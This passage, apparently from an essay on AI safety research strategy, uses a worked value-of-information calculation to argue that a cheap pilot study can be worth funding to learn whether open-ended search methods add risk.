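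Small experiments can be worthwhile even when a full program is not, because they can narrow the estimate of the extra risk. Suppose there is an 80% chance that open-ended methods add no risk and a 20% chance that they add 10 points, for an average of 2 points. If there is a 25% chance that these methods become a main route to capability, and a full search-specific project would remove 10% of the added risk, that project is worth 0.05 point, compared with 0.1 point for the general project. Suppose a small pilot study could show whether the methods add risk. If they do, the search-specific project is worth 0.25 point and the developer should choose it. If they don't, the developer chooses the general project, worth 0.1 point. The average value with the pilot is 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.13 point, compared with 0.1 point for always choosing the general project.

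The pilot is therefore worth up to 0.03 point, about a third of the value of the general project, and is justified if it costs less than that. A real pilot would be less conclusive, and a misleading one could be worse than none. But an experiment costing tens of thousands of dollars, such as a few forked runs with safety tests on every branch, could be worth the money even if its results were far from conclusive.
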